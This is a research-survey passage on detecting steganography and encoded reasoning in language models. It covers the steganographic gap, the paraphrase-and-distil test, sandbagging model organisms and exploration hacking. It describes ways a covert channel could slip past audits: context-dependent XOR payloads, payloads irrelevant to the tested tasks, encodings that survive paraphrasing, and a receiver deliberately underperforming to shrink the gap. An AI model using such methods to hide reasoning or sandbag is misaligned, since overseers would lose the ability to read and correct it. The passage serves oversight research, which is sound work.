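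Later work makes these results less encouraging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) argues that the abilities of password-locked and similar models are so easy to elicit that success with them is weak evidence for an elicitation method. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports models that successfully resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning.

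Demonstrations must also come from a task on which the model is holding back. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that training on tasks where their models weren't sandbagging did little. For a covert channel, a demonstration would be a text that carries a payload. Investigators can produce such texts in encodings they know, but training on them may not unlock an encoding that only the model knows.

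If demonstrations do work, they may have taught the model something new, and some of Taylor and colleagues' harmless models also improved. Either way, the number of bits received is a valid lower bound on what this model can send after training on demonstrations. To find out whether the ability was already there, investigators could give the same demonstrations to a copy saved before the model was trained against the detector. If the audited model needs 4 examples and the earlier copy needs 400, the audited model probably learned something similar after that copy was saved.

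### Planted and naturally arising encodings

Calibration is only informative about the audited model if planted channels resemble those that training pressure produces, and planted channels may be easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, each trained for a narrow purpose. Comparing activations before and after this training, even on unrelated text, revealed what it had been about. An automated investigator with this information identified the general purpose more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, though it sometimes made the intended behaviour harder to learn. A procedure that finds planted channels through such traces might miss a channel that developed during broad training.

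Planted channels may also be unusually hard to find, because the people who plant them can train directly for concealment. Taylor and colleagues say that their sandbagging models may, for this reason, be harder to detect than ones that arise by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked during their original training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

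Even when researchers specify an encoding, a model may use a different one. In 706 of Tailor and colleagues' 7,200 texts, the message appeared in patterns that the instructions hadn't specified, and 675 of these texts came from Gemini. The same checks found no matches in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under one set of instructions, the researchers' original check found no correctly encoded texts among Gemini's 400, yet Gemini recovered 331 of the messages. The researchers knew the messages in advance but had to work out afterwards how they were encoded.

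Skaf and colleagues' models learned to encode their reasoning when a monitor penalised it, which is one of the few examples of an encoding that arose under pressure. Karpov doesn't regard this encoding as steganography, because the models used visible symbols with changed meanings, and an overseer could discover those meanings by questioning the models. Calibration on messages hidden in ordinary prose could therefore give a misleading miss rate for encodings like this one.

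A closer match would be a planted channel where the investigators choose only the payload and the model develops the encoding under similar pressure. This may be difficult to arrange. Karpov reports that he and his colleagues used reinforcement learning to test whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would develop secret messages by itself, and it did not.

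## Measuring what the receiver gains

Hidden messages usually serve a purpose. Simmons's prisoners wanted to escape, and a model that conceals part of its reasoning presumably does so because the reasoning helps it reach an answer. An overseer who can't read a message may still notice its effects, because the message will help someone who can read it make better decisions. The steganographic gap, from the decision-theoretic paper by Anwar and colleagues, uses this idea to compare how much the same message helps a receiver who knows the encoding with how much it helps the Sentinel, an agent with similar abilities who doesn't know the encoding.

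The measure does not depend on what the message looks like, so a model gains nothing directly from having learned to make its messages look ordinary to a detector. The measure also needs no sample of innocent text, but the overseer must be able to intercept the message, replay it to both agents and score their responses safely. A chain of thought meets these conditions, because anyone who has the text can put it in another model's prompt.

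### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how much computation a receiver needs, so it can't measure this kind of help. The gap therefore relies on usable information, which depends on what a stated family of decoders can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept with the example of an encrypted text. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn as much from the encrypted version as from the plain one, but a real reader learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Decryption therefore creates usable information.

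Reasoning can give a receiver usable information about an answer that the question already determines. Suppose a yes-or-no question takes 20 steps to solve, and an agent that has to answer immediately can only guess. If the agent is right every time after reading the worked steps, the steps provide one bit of usable information.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if every decoder in the family V assigns log-probabilities between −B and B, an estimate from N samples is within

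4R + 2B · √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2δ. R measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and it shrinks as N grows. With B = 10 nats, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.54 nats. This gives an upper limit as well as a lower one, but only on what decoders in this family can extract. For large neural networks R may also be too large, or too hard to calculate, for the limit to be useful.

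### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues replace log-probabilities with a score for success at a task, such as the share of correct answers. Let X be the task, Y the correct answer, Z the message, and u the score for a response. The best average score that a family V of decoders can achieve without the message is

U_V(Y | X) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X))],

and U_V(Y | X, Z) is the same with the message. The gain from the message is

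I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X),

and the steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the comparison agent's:

Δ = I_rec − I_comp.

For example, both agents might get 50% of a set of yes-or-no questions right without the message. With it, the receiver gets 90% right and the comparison agent 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the message's benefit is available only to the receiver.

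The gap is in units of task success, and there is no general way to convert it into bits. A single hidden bit that settles a yes-or-no question can raise accuracy from 50% to 100%, while a 1,000-bit payload unrelated to the question leaves accuracy unchanged. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the measure is most sensitive to hidden information that affects decisions. It is a serious drawback for estimating capacity, because a small gap can accompany a very large payload.

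In one special case the gap reduces to the total variation distance, TV. Suppose the task is to say whether a text carries a payload, and half of the texts do. A receiver who always knows gains 50 points over guessing. The best possible detector has an accuracy of (1 + TV) / 2 and so gains TV / 2. The normalised gap is then

1 − TV,

which is 1 for a perfectly secure scheme and 0 for one that the best detector always catches.

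### Controlled tests

Current models are poor at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues mostly simulated the hiding. In one test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote reasoning for maths problems, multiple-choice science and business questions, and a puzzle about a sequence of coin flips. The same model then served as the receiver, reading its original text, and as the comparison agent, reading a copy in which the researchers had enciphered some of the words. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all of them were. This confirms that the measure behaves sensibly, though the researchers did all the hiding, not the model.

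The researchers also trained small models to use codewords when reasoning about coin flips. A model that used four codewords gained 52 points of accuracy from its own reasoning. A comparison agent that knew none of the codewords gained about 4 points, for a normalised gap of 0.92. A comparison agent that knew two of them gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29.

The gap also shrank when the researchers made a comparison agent think for longer about a text with codewords. The agent then more often worked out explicitly what the codewords meant. Whether a text hides something therefore depends partly on how much computation the reader has available.

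In another test, the researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, which determined the decision. Any capable reader can pick up the tone, so the gap should be zero. The trained model and an untrained comparison agent both predicted 88% of the decisions correctly from the summaries. However, the normalised gap was −1 rather than zero, because the comparison agent started from a lower score (about 66%, compared with 77%) and so gained twice as much.

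Neither model could predict the nationality from the summary, even though the tone depended on it. So a model may be able to put information into a text that it can't recover, at least when prompted, and the gap doesn't measure that information.

An open code may also become private later. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in the study that inspired this test started with a tone that anyone could read. After much more training it switched to a code that a base model couldn't read.

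### The paraphrase-and-distil test

Anthropic has used another method of measuring whether hidden content makes a difference. Fabien Roger proposed it in 2025 to look for encodings that a model may have learned during reinforcement learning. It has three steps:

1. Collect chains of thought that led to correct answers, and have another model paraphrase them.
2. Take two copies of the base model, which is the version from before reinforcement learning. Fine-tune one copy on the original chains of thought and the other on the paraphrases. (Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation.)
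3. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the copy trained on paraphrases does just as well, the model apparently didn't need whatever the paraphraser removed. If it does worse, the original wording may have carried hidden reasoning.

Roger applied the test to an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 10,000 chains of thought about maths. The two copies had almost the same accuracy. Roger assumed that paraphrasing, though imperfect, broke at least a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning. On that assumption, encoded reasoning could account for at most five times the observed loss, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while reasoning as a whole accounted for more than 50.

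In February 2026, Anthropic included the test in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

### Six encodings and two paraphrasers

The paraphrase test assumes that the paraphraser removes the encoding and leaves everything else intact. Anwar and colleagues checked this assumption, again with summaries of loan applications. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to encode each applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, and to decide on the loan from the summary alone. They did this for six encodings, two each in the formatting, wording and meaning of the text. Nationality fully determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances alone predicted it about 70% of the time.

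The researchers then had the original Qwen model paraphrase the summaries under two sets of instructions. They adapted the milder set from Roger's test to suit non-mathematical text. In the more aggressive set, they told the model to disrupt every possible hidden channel while keeping the content.

| Encoding | Comparison agent, original text | Receiver, original text | Receiver, mild paraphrase | Receiver, aggressive paraphrase |
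|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting A | 48% | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting B | 66% | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording A | 73% | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording B | 74% | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning A | 52% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning B | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser eliminated only one of the six encodings. The aggressive one disrupted the four that hid the payload in formatting or wording, but had little or no effect on the two that hid it in the meaning, even though most pairs of adjacent words in those paraphrases were new. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so a payload in the meaning should survive it. Roger's calculation assumes that paraphrasing breaks at least a fifth of the link, so it doesn't work for such encodings.

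The aggressive paraphraser also damaged legitimate content. A model that compared 600 originals with their paraphrases judged the content intact in 97% of cases for the mild paraphraser and 84% for the aggressive one. One paraphrase changed annual expenses to monthly expenses of the same amount, a twelvefold error. The researchers also paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no encoding. The comparison agent's accuracy then fell from 67% to 59% on applications that should be rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on those that should be accepted. The vaguer paraphrases tended to omit details that counted against an applicant.

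The receiver scored 38% in the table. About half of the applications deserved acceptance, so a receiver who had lost the signal and guessed would score about 50%. A score well below that suggests that the paraphraser often swapped the two wordings, which reverses the code without erasing it. A new decoder, like the one trained in step 2 of the paraphrase test, could learn the reversed code. The receiver's loss of accuracy may therefore overstate how much of an encoding the paraphraser removes.

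### Why both results are ambiguous

If the two copies in the paraphrase test perform equally well, the original texts may have contained no encoding. An encoding may also have survived paraphrasing, so that both copies learned it. Or the base model may have been unable to learn the encoding from a limited number of examples, so that neither copy did.

If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the model may have relied on an encoding that the paraphraser removed. But the paraphraser may also have damaged ordinary reasoning or written in a style that is harder for the base model to learn. Roger acknowledged that paraphrasing and distillation can confound the result in these ways.

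Anwar and colleagues conclude that the test is a poor way to evaluate encoded reasoning, but they note three limitations of their evidence. They planted the encodings with explicit examples, while encodings that arise during reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also offer more ways to hide information in the meaning than maths does, although even in maths the order in which a model tries approaches could carry a signal. Each encoding in the experiment also had a single purpose, and a real model might combine several.

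The experiment also covered only the paraphrasing step. The researchers didn't train fresh copies on the two sets of texts, so they showed how the complete test can fail without measuring how often it does.

### What the gap measures in these encodings

The gap was positive for all six encodings, including the two that both paraphrasers missed. It ranged from 27 to 52 points, although every encoding carried a one-bit payload, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a larger payload.

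For the encoding called Formatting A, about a third of the measured gap was an error. The summaries were longer and more hesitant than those the researchers had trained the comparison agent on, and the agent responded by accepting every application. When the researchers had the agent rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and the gap fell from 52 to about 35 points.

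Rewriting left the gap for Meaning A at around 50 points. These summaries included invented concerns about some applicants, which misled the comparison agent, but the receiver had learned to ignore them. Anwar and colleagues therefore consider the large gap genuine. This is debatable, because the comparison agent's gain is defined as the gain of the best decoder in its family. A decoder that used only the finances would be correct about 70% of the time, which would reduce the gap to about 30 points. Whether the family includes such a decoder is a judgement call.

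Researchers usually estimate each agent's best possible score by prompting, which may not bring out everything the agent can do. Underestimating the receiver's gain makes the measured gap between it and the comparison agent's gain too small, and underestimating the comparison agent's gain makes the gap too large. So without further assumptions, the measured gap is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true gap.

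### Omitted context

Even an exact measurement of the gap can miss a payload. Anwar and colleagues prove that a message's gap can be zero in one context but positive once the agents have one more piece of information.

In their construction, Y is the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, written as 0 or 1. W is another bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1 and unrelated to Y. The sender encrypts the payload

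M = Y ⊕ W,

where ⊕ (exclusive or, or XOR) gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Y | W | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the auditors leave W out of their test. The receiver decrypts the payload and finds that M is 1. This happens when Y is 0 and W is 1, and equally often when Y is 1 and W is 0, which means the receiver has learned nothing about Y. Both agents can use only the open part of the message, so the gap is zero.

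Once the model is in use, the receiver also knows W, though the payload is still one bit. The receiver can then predict Y correctly every time. For example, if M is 1 and W is 0, Y must be 1. The comparison agent knows W but can't decrypt M, so it still has only the open text to go on. If the open text allows an accuracy of 60%, the gap is 40 percentage points.

W could be anything that differs between the test and actual use. Anwar and colleagues mention the state of an agent's environment, such as web content that auditors can't reproduce, and the model's own awareness of being evaluated. They advise auditors to make the test context as close as possible to the real one. A test could also miss the effect of a message if the receiver stores it and acts on it only after the test has ended.

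### Choosing the tasks

The gap also depends on the task. In another test with enciphered reasoning, Anwar and colleagues left the numbers readable, so a comparison agent could still find most of the answers to the maths questions and the gap on this task stayed near zero. They had also added remarks to some of the texts saying that the model knew it was being tested. When the task was to spot these remarks, the gap rose sharply as more words were enciphered. An auditor who measured the gap only on the maths questions would have concluded that the texts hid very little.

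Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some payload produces a gap of zero on every one, so no such list can detect every payload. Their proof uses an encrypted random bit unrelated to the answers to the listed tasks. Decrypting the bit doesn't help the receiver with any of those tasks, but it gives a 50-point advantage on the new task of guessing the bit. A watermark that identifies a text's origin is a harmless example of such a payload.

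In reply, Anwar and colleagues argue that a payload can escape detection only if, given the open text, it is useless for every task on the list. A sender who helps a receiver with one of those tasks will create a gap, at least if the receiver does its best and both agents read the open text equally well. Adding tasks leaves fewer payloads that can escape, so they recommend choosing tasks that cover the specific harms the auditor is worried about.

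This is a good reason to add tasks, but the proof shows only that an extra task never lets more payloads escape. The number may not change if the new task closely resembles an old one. An unlimited variety of payloads escapes any finite set of tasks, so the set puts no limit on a covert channel's capacity, though it can provide assurance about particular uses of the channel.

### Gaps without a hidden message

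A gap can also appear when nobody is hiding anything, if the comparison agent is worse at reading ordinary content. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no quantity. A competent receiver reads it correctly 69% of the time. A comparison agent that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 percentage points.

A comparison agent can also refuse the task. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and measured how well other models could find a secret value in the text. At the highest level of training, the normalised gap was 0.20 with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as the comparison agent, but 1.00 with the more advanced GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, possibly because its safety training discouraged it from working with obscure text. A gap of 1.00 would normally mean that the comparison agent had no access to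 the hidden information, but here much of the gap probably arose because GPT-5 did not attempt the task.

Differences between readers can also develop without any intention to conceal. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) studied over six million product listings on Etsy. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about whether an AI agent would select the product, while a human study found little or no change for human readers. Sellers may have been optimising their listings for AI agents or copying successful competitors. The estimate is in bits because it uses log-probabilities, which the steganographic gap replaces with task success.

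A weaker comparison agent can also conceal a real gap. If it starts from a low score, it may gain more from the open part of a message than the receiver does, which offsets what the receiver gains from the hidden part. In the tests with enciphered words, this effect produced negative gaps for a 3-billion-parameter model when most of the text was still readable.

Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement with several comparison agents. If the gap persists with very capable agents, hidden information becomes a more likely explanation than a difference in ability. Auditors could also use human readers as a fixed standard, which would show whether the text helps a model in ways that humans can't follow. This comparison is useful for oversight, but it doesn't distinguish deliberate concealment from reasoning that is just hard to understand.

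### Training against the gap

Once developers use the gap as a training target, Goodhart's law applies to it too. Anwar and colleagues have already trained a paraphraser this way, a 3-billion-parameter model that rewrote the reasoning with codewords about coin flips. The reward increased as the gap shrank, which the paraphraser could achieve either by making the hidden content readable to the comparison agent or by destroying it for the receiver. To discourage destruction, the researchers added a penalty whenever the receiver's answer got worse.

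The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by increasing the comparison agent's gain, while the receiver's stayed about the same. Another paraphraser, trained with the penalty but without a reward for reducing the gap, did not do this. The training therefore seems to have taught the paraphraser to translate the codewords into plain language, which is what an overseer would want.

However, the reward depended on one comparison agent and one task, and Anwar and colleagues describe no test of the finished paraphraser with other agents or tasks. The gap was an optimisation target, like a detector used in training. A low gap shows that this comparison agent can now use the rewritten text for this task, but not that the text is free of other payloads.

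Training the model that writes the reasoning would be riskier than training a separate paraphraser, because the sender could then adapt. The reward might encourage it to reason openly, but it might equally favour payloads that are irrelevant to the chosen task or depend on context missing from the test, since both theorems show that such payloads leave the gap at zero. If the same model is also the receiver, it could lower the gap by deliberately doing badly in the test.

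Anwar and colleagues think that such underperformance would be harder here than in ordinary evaluations. A receiver that ignored its own reasoning altogether would attract attention, so it would have to match the comparison agent's score closely. Auditors could make this harder by keeping the comparison agent's identity secret or by using several. But training provides feedback on the difference between the two scores, so a model could learn to match a comparison agent without being told which one it is. After training, auditors would need comparison agents, tasks and contexts that had not been used to calculate the reward.
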